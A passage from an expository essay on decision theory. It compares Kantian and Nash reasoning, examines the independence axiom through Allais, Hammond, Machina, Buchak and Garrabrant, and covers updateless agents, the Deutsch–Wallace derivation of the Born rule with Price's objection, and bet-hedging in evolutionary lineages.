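player 1: x₁(12 − x₁ − x₂)

player 2: x₂(12 − x₁ − x₂)

If both are Nash players, player 1 treats x₂ as fixed and chooses x₁ = (12 − x₂)/2. Player 2 does the same, so each catches 4 and gets 4 × 4 = 16. A Kantian player supposes that both will catch the same amount x and maximises x(12 − 2x). The best common amount is 3, which gives each player 3 × 6 = 18.

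Each player could still gain by catching more. If player 1 catches 3, player 2's best reply is 4.5, which gives her 20.25 and leaves player 1 with 13.5. A critic will say that a Kantian player is asking the wrong question, since her restraint doesn't cause anyone else's. Roemer partly agrees, and *Roemer's ridiculous Kantian equilibrium* (2019), a hostile blog post, quotes him as saying that he does not claim Kantian optimisation is rational in one-shot games. He thinks people who deal with each other repeatedly may develop a sense of solidarity and come to optimise this way. That makes it a moral practice with good results, but doesn't settle what a selfish stranger has reason to do.

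### Three reasons to cooperate with a twin

The twin Prisoner's Dilemma shows that people can recommend cooperation for quite different reasons. The payoffs are the same as before, but the players are so alike that they will almost certainly make the same choice. One argument for cooperating relies on this correlation, as it did for the two prisoners under EDT. If r is the probability that they choose alike, a selfish evidential agent expects

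cooperating: 3r

defecting: r + 5(1 − r) = 5 − 4r

She should cooperate when r is above 5/7, while a causal agent should defect whatever r is. Gold and Colman side with the causal agent and say that most decision theorists do too, since a correlation without causal influence seems a poor reason to act. A defender of FDT would answer that the same function produces both twins' choices.

Another argument assumes that the twins share the aim of increasing their total payoff. Cooperating raises the total from 5 to 6 if the other twin cooperates and from 2 to 5 if the other defects. Each twin should therefore cooperate however likely they are to choose alike, and she can reach this conclusion by evaluating her own act alone.

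Universalisation requires neither correlation nor shared aims. A selfish Kantian twin would like both to cooperate more than she would like both to defect, by 3 to 1, and she cooperates for that reason. The three grounds separate once the other player is a stranger whose choice has no connection with hers:

| Ground | Dilemma with a twin | Dilemma with a stranger | Hi-Lo with a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
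| Correlation | Cooperate | Defect | Depends on p |
| Shared aims | Cooperate | Cooperate | Depends on p |
| Universalisation | Cooperate | Cooperate | High |

The last column shows why altruism can't replace choosing jointly. Team reasoning also solves Hi-Lo, but it can assign different acts to different people. Someone who asks what everyone should do can't do this, and so can't solve a problem in which two copies must choose differently.

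### When only some people cooperate

Harsanyi's rule utilitarians can adapt to partial compliance because they take everyone else's behaviour as given. Suppose that 100 of the measure's 1,000 supporters will stay at home whatever happens. The remaining 900 can still pass it, so they vote, or each votes with a higher probability than before. If only 700 are rule utilitarians and the rest stay at home, they can't reach the 801 votes needed, so they should stay at home too. But they have to know roughly how many rule utilitarians there are.

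A Kantian player can do much worse against a Nash player. Roemer's more general test compares the current quantities with those obtained by multiplying everyone's by the same factor a. In the fishing example, player 1's payoff would be ax₁(12 − a(x₁ + x₂)), so she is content with the current quantities only if they total 6 or she catches nothing. If player 2 is a Nash player who catches (12 − x₁)/2, both are satisfied only when player 1 catches nothing and player 2 catches 6, for a payoff of 36.

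As a remedy, Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization*, suggest that a Kantian player scale only what each person contributes above the Nash level. They consider a game in which each player contributes to something that benefits both. Suppose, for illustration, that every unit contributed is worth 2 to each player and that contributing x costs the contributor x²/2. A Nash player contributes 2 whatever the other does, while two Kantian players contribute 4 each. A Kantian who meets a Nash player and scales total contributions gives about 3.24. If she scales only contributions above 2, the Nash player's extra contribution is zero and stays zero under any scaling, so she can no longer imagine him contributing more. Her best choice is then to contribute 2 as well.

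| Who meets | Scaling total contributions | Scaling only the extra |
|---|---|---|
| Two Kantians | 8 each | 8 each |
| Kantian and Nash player | 5.24 and 8.47 | 6 each |
| Two Nash players | 6 each | 6 each |

With the second method, a Kantian never does worse than a Nash player would in her place, and does better when she meets another Kantian. Sloev and Lianos show that natural selection would then favour Kantians, at least if players can recognise each other's type and two Kantians settle on the better of their two equilibria. They stress that a Kantian applies the same test to everyone, but in practice she cooperates with cooperators and otherwise acts in her own interest, much like Gauthier's constrained maximiser. Sloev and Lianos leave open how she should choose the level from which to scale.

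### Different interests and unequal positions

Choosing jointly is harder when people want different things, because someone has to decide what counts as best for the group. Team reasoning theorists often use the average or the sum of the payoffs. Radzvilas objects to equating the team's interests with the average. One might object because a lone cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma can raise the average while getting nothing.

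People in unequal positions may also disagree about what everyone should do. Suppose fishing is more tiring for player 2, so catching x₁ lowers player 1's payoff by x₁²/2, while catching x₂ lowers player 2's by x₂². Player 1 would like both of them to catch 2.4 and player 2 would like both to catch 2, so they now answer Roemer's simple question differently.

His test of multiplying everyone's quantity by the same factor does have one. If player 1 catches 3 and player 2 catches 1.5, their payoffs after scaling by a are 36a − 18a² and 18a − 9a². Both are highest at a = 1, where they equal 18 and 9, so neither player would want to scale the quantities up or down. No other quantities give a higher total payoff. But if both had played as Nash players, they would have got about 16.07 and 9.52, so player 2 does worse under the cooperative arrangement and might reasonably ask why she should accept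 it.

Sugden's version of team reasoning requires everyone to gain, which answers this complaint, at least when the benchmark is what people would get without cooperating. If player 1 paid player 2 any amount between about 0.52 and 1.93, both would be better off than under Nash play. All these arrangements have the same total of 27, so ranking joint policies by the total can't determine how much player 1 should pay.

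## The case for judging the whole spread of outcomes

A group that ranks joint policies by their total payoff ignores how that payoff is divided among its members. Expected utility treats possible outcomes in much the same way. It allows for some caution about money, because a second million dollars can be worth less to an agent than the first. But once the agent has assigned a utility and a probability to an outcome, that outcome adds the same amount to a policy's value whatever else the policy might lead to.

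Some decision theorists think an outcome's contribution to a policy's value can depend on what the policy yields in other branches. If so, what an agent should do after a coin lands tails can depend on what she would have received had it landed heads, even when nobody has predicted her choice.

### Independence and the sure-thing principle

A lottery assigns probabilities to outcomes. According to the independence axiom, for any lotteries A, B and C and any probability p above zero,

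A is at least as good as B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C is at least as good as pB + (1 − p)C

where pA + (1 − p)C is the lottery that leads to A with probability p and to C otherwise. The agent has the same chance of C either way, so C shouldn't affect her choice. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern combined this axiom with two others. One requires her to rank all lotteries consistently, and the other rules out sudden jumps in her preferences when probabilities change slightly. Anyone who satisfies all three ranks lotteries by expected utility, for some assignment of utilities.

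Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle plays a similar role when the agent supplies her own probabilities. If she would prefer one act to another on learning that an event has happened, and also on learning that it hasn't, she should prefer that act before she knows. Someone who would rather cycle than take the train if it rains, and also if it stays dry, should cycle. Savage made this precise with the postulate that if two acts have the same results whenever an event doesn't happen, those shared results shouldn't affect the choice between them.

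In 1953, the economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which many people violate both principles. A random draw picks one of 100 tickets. The agent chooses between A and B, and separately between C and D:

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

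Many people choose B over A and C over D. But A and B pay the same as each other on tickets 1–89, and so do C and D, so by Savage's postulate only the other eleven tickets should affect either choice. On those, A is identical to C and B is identical to D, so anyone who chooses B should also choose D. No assignment of utilities fits both B and C. If $0 has a utility of 0, choosing B requires 0.11 × u($1 million) to be greater than 0.10 × u($5 million), and choosing C requires the reverse.

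A defender of expected utility might say that getting nothing from A is a worse outcome than getting nothing from C, because the agent could have had a certain million and will be bitterly disappointed. Thoma, in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), replies that someone could care only about money and still choose B and C without being obviously irrational. Another problem is that if the description of an outcome can include the whole lottery it came from, almost any preferences will fit the theory.

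### Abandoning one's own plan

The usual argument against these preferences is that they cause trouble when the agent chooses in stages. In a version Thoma adapts from the economist Mark Machina, an agent called Frieda first learns whether the ticket is one of the first 89. If it isn't, she chooses between a certain $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. This choice is the same whether she began with the first pair of lotteries or the second.

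Suppose Frieda prefers the certain million at that point. If she began with A and B, she gets B, as she wanted. If she began with C and D, she gets D, although she would have chosen C in advance. An agent who preferred the gamble would end up with A when she had wanted B. Either agent has to abandon one of her plans if she makes the later choice the same way both times.

Frieda can foresee this. Suppose someone offers, before the draw, to bind her to C for $100. If she likes C enough more than D, she will pay. Whichever ticket is drawn, she then has $100 less than if she had refused the offer and taken the gamble anyway. Her choices together guaranteed a loss, though no single one did. Someone who maximises expected utility has no reason to pay, because their later choices agree with the plan they ranked highest.

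### Hammond's argument and Machina's reply

In 1988, the economist Peter Hammond turned this kind of problem into a general argument for expected utility. He required an agent to treat the rest of a decision tree exactly as she would if she faced it on its own, and to make the same choices in the tree as she would if she chose a complete plan at the start.

These two requirements lead to independence. Suppose she prefers A to B, and faces that choice in a tree where she reaches it with probability p and otherwise gets C. The first requirement means she takes A if she reaches the choice. At the start, her complete plans amount to pA + (1 − p)C and pB + (1 − p)C, so by the second requirement she must prefer the first plan. This holds whatever C is. Adding a continuity condition gives expected utility, although *The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory*, a survey on an online forum, notes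 that the result is a separate ranking for each state of information. Hammond needs further assumptions to get a single utility function for all of them.

Machina rejects the first requirement because it assumes that outcomes in unrealised branches no longer matter. When Frieda reaches her choice between the certain million and the gamble in the second problem, she has already run an 89 per cent risk of getting nothing. Machina, quoted by Thoma, says that such a risk is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", but still relevant. Frieda can therefore see the gamble as the last part of C and the certain million as the last part of D, and take the gamble. In the first problem she can take the million as the last part of B, so she carries out her plan in both problems.

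Judging the whole spread of outcomes is easiest to accept where fairness is involved. Suppose someone has one bar of chocolate and two friends, and would rather toss a coin for it than give it to either friend. Once the coin has landed, she could give the chocolate to the winner or toss again. If she ignored the first toss, she would always prefer another and would never hand over the chocolate. A resolute agent would stop because she had planned to, but Machina's agent stops because she takes the first toss into account and so prefers to stop.

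Grant, Roorda and Yang (2022) study preferences of this kind in *The 'Sure-Thing Principle' and the Optimality of Consistent Plans*. They imagine an investor who will choose between a wind farm and a small nuclear reactor after a presidential election. After a Republican win, she prefers whichever project she had planned for a Democratic win. Her preferences violate Savage's postulate, but she is always willing to carry out the plan she ranked highest in advance.

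She may also be willing to carry out a plan that isn't the best. Suppose she ranks the wind farm in both cases first, the reactor in both cases second, and the two mixed plans last. If she plans on the reactor, she will stick to it whoever wins, because changing her mind after only one result would give her a mixed plan. She is like the two Hi-Lo players who both choose Low. Grant and colleagues prove that an agent avoids getting stuck this way if and only if her preferences satisfy a condition weaker than Savage's. The condition is that if she can't improve a plan by switching to another only when an event happens, or only when it doesn't, then she can't improve it by switching in both cases. An agent who violates even this condition has to compare whole policies, because checking one choice at a time won't always lead her to the best one.

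### Risk-weighted expected utility

Lara Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, defends a specific alternative to expected utility. In her theory, an agent has a utility for each outcome, a probability for each state and a risk function r, which determines how much weight she gives to a chance of doing better. If a lottery's outcomes run from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, its risk-weighted expected utility is

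REU = u(x₁) + r(P(x₂ or better)) · [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(P(xₙ)) · [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

In Buchak's theory, an agent values a gamble by starting with the utility she is sure to get and adding each possible improvement, weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that much and r is her risk function. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. Buchak gives the example of Rhoda, whose risk function is r(p) = p². An even chance of 0 or 100 is worth only 0.5² × 100 = 25 to her.

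Rhoda can have Allais's preferences. Suppose that $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. Then

A: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × (2 − 1) = 0.9901

B: 1

C: 0.10² × 2 = 0.02

D: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121

She prefers B to A and C to D. But if she learns that the ticket is one of the last eleven and applies the formula again, the gamble is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, and the certain million is worth 1, so she would take the gamble and abandon her plan to choose B.

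The philosopher R. A. Briggs objects that this leads her to turn down something better. Suppose someone offers to tell Rhoda whether the ticket is one of the first 89 before she chooses between A and B, and to add a bonus worth 0.001 whatever happens. If she is sophisticated, she predicts that she will take the gamble, which makes accepting worth 0.9911 to her, so she declines and gets B, worth 1. Yet accepting the offer and then taking the million would have guaranteed her 1.001.

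The first of Buchak's two replies is that a sophisticated agent never has the option worth 1.001. Before the information arrives, Rhoda can't choose for her later self, and afterwards she no longer wants the million. Like Hedden, Buchak compares an agent's earlier and later selves to two people who each choose sensibly but end up with less than they could have had. The comparison seems weaker for Rhoda than for Hedden's Russian nobleman, because her utilities and risk function never change.

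Her second reply is that Rhoda can be resolute, accept the offer and take the million as planned. Buchak doesn't decide between these replies, but says the second may be better if one person at different times is unified in a way that separate people aren't. If Rhoda is sophisticated, she may refuse free information, and if she is resolute, she must sometimes ignore what her own formula recommends for the choice in front of her.

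Richard Pettigrew has tried to show that Rhoda maximises expected utility after all, with utilities that also reflect her attitude to risk. Take a lottery whose outcomes have utilities of 3, 5 and 6 and probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Its risk-weighted value is 4.14. Pettigrew's method replaces the utilities with 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4, whose ordinary expected value is also 4.14. It is hard to see what these new utilities could measure, because the best outcome now has the lowest one. Buchak also points out that subtracting 3 from all the original utilities doesn't change Rhoda's preferences, but it changes the new utilities to 0, 2.2 and 1.2, which puts the outcomes in a different order.

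Pettigrew has another argument, which doesn't involve choices over time. Consider a bet that pays 100 on heads and another that pays 100 on tails. Someone who maximises expected utility values each at 50, while Rhoda values each at 25. Whichever way the coin lands, one bet pays 100 and the other pays 0, so the squared errors add up to 5,000 for the first agent and 6,250 for Rhoda. If the value of an act is an estimate of what it will yield, Rhoda's estimates are certain to be less accurate. Buchak thinks the value of an act measures how well it serves the agent's aims, rather than estimating what it will yield, and that an agent may reasonably give more weight to how badly things could go.

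### Thoma on what counts as an end

Thoma argues that choices over time can't establish the sure-thing principle as a general requirement of rationality. Her argument depends on what an agent's ends are, since we can judge whether the agent pursues them well only once we know which of the agent's attitudes to take as given.

Suppose Frieda's preferences between lotteries are among her ends. If the lotteries that count are the ones still open to her, she does well to take the certain million, and it doesn't matter that she would have planned otherwise. If the lotteries that count are the ones that were open at the start, she does well to take the gamble, and she has no reason to treat the later choice as if it stood alone. Each view supports one of Hammond's requirements and undermines the other. If both sets of lotteries count, Frieda has conflicting ends and must compromise between them,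 but that gives her no reason to change her ends to remove the conflict.

Thoma also thinks that this understanding of ends permits too much. Someone who wanted certainty for its own sake could rationally take a guaranteed $10 over a lottery that pays either $20 or $30. To rule this out, we have to say that only outcomes are ends and that lotteries are means to them.

On that view, Frieda makes a mistake when she pays $100 to bind herself, because she ends up with less money on every ticket. But she can avoid the mistake without changing her preferences. Thoma's example is a Cookie Monster who wants only cookies and can swap 40 of them for an even chance of 100. Neither choice clearly serves his desire better, so rationality seems to permit both. By the same reasoning, Frieda can refuse to pay and then take the gamble, even though she would prefer the million at that point. The philosopher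 Teddy Seidenfeld defends agents like her by denying that they can do this, much as Buchak does for Rhoda. Thoma replies that it is impossible only for someone who insists on following her later preference, and Frieda needn't insist on that if outcomes are all that matter.

A defender of expected utility can answer that Frieda now avoids a loss only by acting against her own preferences, which an expected utility maximiser never has to do. Thoma accepts that this makes expected utility one good way to avoid the loss. She concludes only that other ways are rational too, which doesn't show that Frieda has any reason to keep her preferences.

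### A couple choosing a city

Scott Garrabrant, who writes about decision theory on LessWrong, gives a different reason to care about the spread of outcomes. Alice and Bob are a married couple choosing where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, but Bob may also get a job he would love in California. Suppose their utilities are:

| | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
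| Boston | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| California | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |

Garrabrant calls his approach geometric rationality. In this example, the couple work out each person's expected utility and multiply the two, which gives the same ranking as the geometric mean. Multiplying penalises plans that leave either of them with very little. If Atlanta and Boston are the only options, they choose Boston, because its product is 0.24 and Atlanta's is 0.2.

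Now suppose Bob has a 0.8 chance of the job and they have agreed to move to California if he gets it. They still need a fallback:

Atlanta: (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1) × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.44 × 0.84 = 0.3696

Boston: (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3) × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.30 × 0.96 = 0.288

They choose Atlanta. Bob will probably get what he wants in California, so it seems fair for Alice to get what she wants otherwise. This violates the independence axiom, because adding the same chance of California to both options reverses their preference. With these utilities, any chance of California between 1/14 and 1 has this effect.

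The reversal depends on averaging before multiplying. If the couple multiplied their utilities for each city and then averaged the products, they would be maximising expected utility, with the product as their joint utility. Boston would then be the better fallback, by 0.288 to 0.28.

Suppose Bob doesn't get the job. If the couple decide again using what they now know, they will prefer Boston and may pay to change their plans. Garrabrant thinks they should go to Atlanta and refuse to pay. They chose Atlanta because Bob had a good chance of California, and that is still true even though he didn't get the job. Garrabrant would give the same advice if they had never discussed a fallback, so the couple are updateless and not just resolute.

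The same rule can favour tossing a coin. If Alice and Bob have no chance of California, an even chance of Atlanta or Boston is worth 0.65 × 0.5 = 0.325, which is more than either city is worth. Expected utility never ranks a coin toss above both of its possible results. As with the chocolate, the couple must accept the result, because the rule could favour another toss if they recalculated.

One difficulty with Garrabrant's rule is that its answer depends on where zero falls on each person's utility scale. Doubling all of Alice's utilities makes no difference, but subtracting 0.3 from them gives Boston a utility of zero for her and changes the couple's first choice to Atlanta. Expected utility doesn't have this problem, since adding or subtracting a constant never changes its ranking. Garrabrant's rule therefore needs a way to set each person's zero.

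Bob might also complain that he is giving something up in return for good luck he never had. The couple can at least answer that Alice has a claim too, and that their plan gave each of them a fair chance. Garrabrant thinks an individual can be similarly fair to her different kinds of preferences. This argument is less convincing, because it isn't clear whom she would wrong by reconsidering, unless all the branches are real and contain people like her.

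### Does an updateless agent need expected utility?

Garrabrant generalises from such cases in a comment on the LessWrong discussion *Why the Focus on Expected Utility Maximisers*. He says that every argument for expected utility he knows of assumes that an agent who observes something stops caring about the worlds where she would have observed something else. Updateless agents still care about those worlds. His description fairly describes Hammond's first requirement, but not every argument. Pettigrew's argument about estimates doesn't involve observations, and one can also find the independence axiom plausible as a condition on a single ranking of policies, made before anything happens.

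Arguments for expected utility usually show that an agent who violates it makes conflicting choices in different situations. But an updateless agent chooses only once, when she picks a complete policy, and everything she does afterwards follows from it. Vladimir Nesov suggests that she therefore has no second choice that could conflict with the first, so there is no reason for her ranking of policies to take the form of expected utility.

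The obvious reply is that UDT, as usually defined, maximises expected utility over policies. Paying the counterfactual mugger doesn't violate independence either, even though refusing is better after tails and paying is better from the prior. The axiom applies only when the rest of the lottery is the same, and the two policies also lead to different results after heads. In the couple's case, by contrast, both plans include the same chance of California.

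This reply shows how people have defined UDT, not that an updateless agent must value policies that way. *The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory* points out that expected utility entered UDT as a placeholder, without an argument for it. An updateless agent could use Rhoda's risk function instead. Suppose the mugger predicts perfectly and pays a prize of Z dollars after heads. If her utility equals dollars, paying is worth

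−100 + 0.5² × (Z + 100) = 0.25Z − 75

so she pays only if the prize is above $300. An updateless agent who maximises expected utility pays if it is above $100. At $250, they give different answers although both choose policies from the prior.

Nesov's argument therefore has some force against anyone who defends expected utility by pointing to conflicts between choices. It doesn't support risk-weighted or geometric rules in particular, because an agent with only one choice to make could rank policies in any order without conflict. One could require consistency among the choices she would have made if some policies had been unavailable, but Nesov objects that she isn't in those situations. He also thinks that decision theory needs some principle of coherence, even if it isn't expected utility, and he doesn't think updatelessness can supply one. He suggests that utility functions originally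 make sense for agents who update and choose many times. Such an agent could keep her utilities after becoming updateless, but she would have lost her original reason for averaging them.

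## Branches and populations that all exist

An updateless agent who pays the counterfactual mugger gives up $100 for the sake of a branch that never happened. Paying would look less strange if that branch also existed and contained someone very like her who was $10,000 richer. If she cared about that person and thought the prediction depended on her choice, she could justify paying even under the act-level rule, because paying would help a real person.

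Two literatures deal with cases where everyone affected by a joint policy exists. One is about an interpretation of quantum mechanics in which every possible result of a measurement occurs. The other is about lineages of organisms, which can grow faster when their members don't all behave the same way.

### Every result of a measurement

Quantum mechanics assigns each possible result of a measurement a number called an amplitude. The squared size of the amplitude is the result's weight, and the weights add up to 1. According to the Born rule, which fits experiments extremely well, a result's probability equals its weight. If an electron has a weight of 2/3 for spin up and 1/3 for spin down, about two-thirds of measurements on such electrons give spin up.

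In 1957, the physicist Hugh Everett proposed that both results occur every time. On this view, the world divides into branches that hardly affect one another, and one version of the observer sees spin up while another sees spin down. In *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*, the philosopher David Wallace (2026) argues that this many-worlds interpretation is the only adequate way to understand current physics, but he admits that the claim is controversial. If both results are certain to occur, however, it isn't clear what a probability of 2/3 could mean, or why someone choosing a bet should care about the branches' weights.

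### The Deutsch–Wallace argument

The physicist David Deutsch offered an answer in *Quantum Theory of Probability and Decisions* (1999). He argued that a rational agent who accepts only the non-probabilistic part of quantum mechanics will still bet as if each result had a probability equal to its weight. Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, develops this into a theorem about an agent who believes the many-worlds interpretation and knows the weights. Apart from assumptions about which acts are available, the main axioms are:

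| Axiom | What it requires of the agent |
|---|---|
| Ordering | She ranks the available acts consistently |
| Diachronic consistency | If her future self in each branch would prefer one continuation to another, she prefers a plan with those continuations |
| Branching indifference | She doesn't mind a measurement that leaves everyone's reward unchanged |
| State supervenience | Her preferences between acts depend only on the physical states they produce |
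| Continuity | Very small changes to two acts don't reverse her preference between them |

Suppose spin up and spin down each have a weight of 1/2. One bet pays the agent a prize on up, and another pays the same prize on down. After either bet, she could erase every record of the spin and keep only the prize. By branching indifference, her future selves wouldn't mind the erasure, so by diachronic consistency she doesn't mind it either. After the erasure, both bets produce the same physical state, in which a branch with the prize and a branch without it have equal weight. By state supervenience she is indifferent between the bets with erasure, and by ordering she is indifferent between the original ones.

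Suppose an agent bets on a measurement, and the branch in which she wins the prize has a weight of 2/3. She can split that branch into two equal branches by making another measurement that doesn't affect the prize. She then has three branches of weight 1/3, two of which contain the prize, just as if she had bet on two results of a measurement with three equally weighted results. Wallace uses such steps to show that only the total weight of each reward matters.

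The rest of the proof constructs utilities. The best reward has a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. A third reward has a utility of 0.6 if she is indifferent between getting it in every branch and getting the best reward with weight 0.6 and the worst with weight 0.4. Suppose a bet gives the best reward weight 0.5, the third 0.3 and the worst 0.2. By diachronic consistency, she can replace the third reward with its equivalent, so the bet is worth the same to her as getting the best reward with weight 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.68 and the worst with the remaining weight. The bet's expected utility, with weights used as probabilities, is also 0.68.

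Wallace rejects branch counting, the rule that the agent should weight all branches equally, because it conflicts with branching indifference and diachronic consistency taken together. Under this rule, a bet that gives her a prize worth r in one of two branches is worth r/2. If the version of her with the prize made another measurement, two of three branches would contain the prize and the bet would be worth 2r/3, although nobody had gained anything. Wallace also argues that there is no definite number of branches to count, because branching happens continuously and the division into branches is partly arbitrary.

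### Independence under another name

Wallace's proof of the Born rule relies heavily on diachronic consistency, which resembles the two requirements in Hammond's argument for expected utility. Mandolesi (2018), in *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, isolates the part of this condition he calls Branch Independence, which requires an agent choosing between two acts to ignore any branch in which they are equally good. This is a many-worlds version of the independence axiom.

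Mandolesi tests it with three bets on spins whose two results have equal weight:

| Bet | Result in weights |
|---|---|
| A | $1,000 with weight 1/2, −$100 with weight 1/2 |
| B | $1,000 with weight 1/2, $0 with weight 1/2 |
| C: take B, then take A in the branches that got $0 | $1,000 with weight 3/4, −$100 with weight 1/4 |

If she prefers A to not betting, then by diachronic consistency she must prefer C to B. But she might object that B already guarantees that some of her successors get $1,000, and that C only adds some who lose $100. To answer her, one has to say that C gives the $1,000 branches more total weight and that this is an improvement. Mandolesi complains that she has no reason to accept this before the proof has shown that weight matters.

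Wallace defends diachronic consistency by pointing out that people branch trillions of times a second. If their later selves kept wanting to undo their plans, they could never act. This is a good reason to want earlier and later selves to agree, but they could agree without Branch Independence. In the single-world case, Machina's agent carries out her plans because she still takes past risks into account. Similarly, an agent who has just got $0 from bet B might turn down A because she knows other versions of her have $1,000. Her earlier self would have wanted her to turn it down, so the two agree. Wallace could reply that nobody can keep track of so many other branches, but this would be a practical argument for ignoring them.

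### Price's objection

In *Decisions, Decisions*, Price (2008) asks why someone who believes that all branches are real should judge them by a weighted average. He imagines that a shark has bitten off his right leg. Surgeons offer to replace it with a copy of his left leg, and he accepts the small risks of the operation. Then he learns that they will make a mirror-image copy of his whole body, take its one good leg and leave the copy with none. He is much less willing to go ahead, and it wouldn't reassure him to hear that the legless man will be in another branch with a very low weight.

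In a single world, an agent can largely ignore an unlikely victim because the victim will probably never exist. In many worlds, the victim is certain to exist, and Price sees no reason why a low weight should make the victim's suffering matter less. Choosing a bet therefore looks like dividing benefits among a group, where judging by the average lets small gains for most people outweigh a disaster for one. Price suggests that an agent might instead set a minimum for all her successors. She might also accept small losses for most of them so that one is certain to win a jackpot.

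Wallace replies that an agent can express much of this concern through her utilities. Suppose a bet gives a gain worth 1 with weight 0.99 and an injury worth −10 with weight 0.01. Its expected utility is 0.89, so she accepts. If she instead values the injury at −1,000, the expected utility is −9.01 and she declines. She is still maximising expected utility with weights as probabilities. If she would refuse the bet however small the weight of the injury, she violates continuity. Wallace thinks the physical case for continuity is very strong, but he says one could extend the theorem to allow infinitely bad outcomes.

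This reply works for a concern about how badly anyone fares, but it works less well for a concern about equality. Price says many parents would rather leave $1,000 to each of seven children than $1,100 to six and $1,000 to the seventh. Suppose an agent feels the same way about two branches. She prefers $1,100 in both to $1,000 in both, and prefers $1,000 in both to $1,100 in one and $1,000 in the other. If $1,100 has a higher utility than $1,000, every weighted average of the branches' utilities ranks the unequal result above $1,000 in both.

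Wallace could count "$1,000 while another version of me has more" as a separate reward. He does something similar for a student who would like to study physics in one branch and history in another. But he admits that decision theory would be unworkable if the utility of every reward depended on how it came about. Defenders of expected utility face the same difficulty when they redescribe the outcomes in Allais's lotteries.

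Price rejects the premise that preferences about the whole world must come from separate preferences about each branch. He also denies that anyone has shown why a branch's weight should affect how much a person's welfare matters. Wallace rejects the premise that this is a question of fairness between different people. He thinks each successor is related to the agent just as her future self would be in a single world, so she has the same kind of reason to care about all of them. Hilary Greaves, another defender of the approach, also stressed that everyone affected is "me". Price answers that it makes no difference who the affected people are, since a parent on her deathbed can choose rationally between futures she won't experience, based on what she cares about now.

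Philosophers also dispute what could justify the axioms. Adlam and Barandes, in *Against Many Worlds* (2026), point out that nobody can defend them by showing that agents who follow them are more likely to succeed, since the argument is supposed to explain what "likely" means. Wallace thinks ordinary decision theory is no better off, because most of its defenders simply assume that people should be guided by known objective probabilities.

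If all the branches are real, it is easier to see why an agent might still care about the rest of her policy after a measurement, since real people live with its results. But she also has more reason to ask whether a weighted average is fair to those people.

### Why lineages hedge their bets

In evolutionary theory, it is clearer what to add up. Suppose each member of a lineage is either active or dormant each year. An active member leaves 4 offspring in a good year and none in a bad one, and a dormant member leaves 1 in either. Parents die after reproducing, and good and bad years are equally likely.

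An active member has 2 expected offspring and a dormant one has 1, but if every member were active, the first bad year would wipe out the lineage. After ten years, a lineage with one founder would have an expected size of 1,024, but only because it would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of having 1,048,576 members. Otherwise, it would be extinct.

If a fraction x of a large lineage is active, it grows by a factor of 1 + 3x in a good year and 1 − x in a bad one:

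| Fraction active | Good year | Bad year | Average factor | Long-run yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 2/3 | 1.33 | 1.15 |
| 1/2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.12 |
| 2/3 | 3 | 1/3 | 1.67 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The long-run growth rate is the geometric mean of the two factors, because the lineage's size after many years is its original size multiplied by each year's factor. About half the years are good, so the lineage grows fastest with a third of its members active, typically by a factor of 2 × 2/3 = 4/3 every two years, or about 1.15 a year.

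Biologists call this bet-hedging. *Adaptive noise* defines it as giving up some arithmetic mean fitness for a higher geometric mean over many generations. According to *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited*, biologists first proposed it to explain why some seeds of annual plants don't germinate. The members needn't differ genetically. In the "adaptive coin-flipping" that William Cooper and Robert Kaplan described in 1982, organisms with the same genes develop differently by chance. If each member independently has a 1/3 chance of being active, a large lineage will have about the right mix every year. Outside observers can't easily tell whether variety within a population comes from this kind of randomising or from genetic differences.

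The members have to randomise separately. If one shared coin made them all active with probability 1/3 and all dormant otherwise, the lineage would have a 1/6 chance of dying out every year. Mixing also helps only because a bad year affects every active member at once. If each active member instead had its own independent chance of a good or bad year, its prospects would be the same, but about half of a large all-active lineage would succeed each year. The lineage would steadily double, so it would be best for every member to be active.

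### Growth as a kind of expected utility

Taking logarithms turns the product of yearly factors into a sum. Over many years, the average logarithm approaches its expected value, which for the best mix is

½ log 2 + ½ log(2/3) = ½ log(4/3) ≈ 0.144

and e^0.144 is about 1.15. Maximising the long-run growth rate therefore means maximising the expected logarithm of each year's growth factor. This conflicts with maximising the expected number of offspring, but it is still a way of maximising expected utility, with the logarithm as the utility function. (The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so extinction needs the same special treatment as an injury that no gain could outweigh.)

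It may seem that the members are sacrificing themselves for the lineage, since a dormant one gives up half its expected offspring. Grafen (1999), in *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging*, argues that this is an illusion. An individual's contribution to later generations depends on its share of the population, so one should divide its offspring by the population's growth factor. When a third of the population is active, the expected relative numbers are:

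active: ½ × 4/2 + ½ × 0 = 1

dormant: ½ × 1/2 + ½ × 1/(2/3) = 1

Neither type does better. If half the population were active, the figures would be 0.8 for active members and 1.2 for dormant ones, so selection would favour dormancy. So at the mix that is best for the lineage, no individual could do better by switching, much as Harsanyi's voters are indifferent about voting at the best joint probability. Grafen prefers this description because individuals can behave as if they were making decisions, whereas the bearers of a genotype don't decide anything as a group.

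### From selection to rational choice

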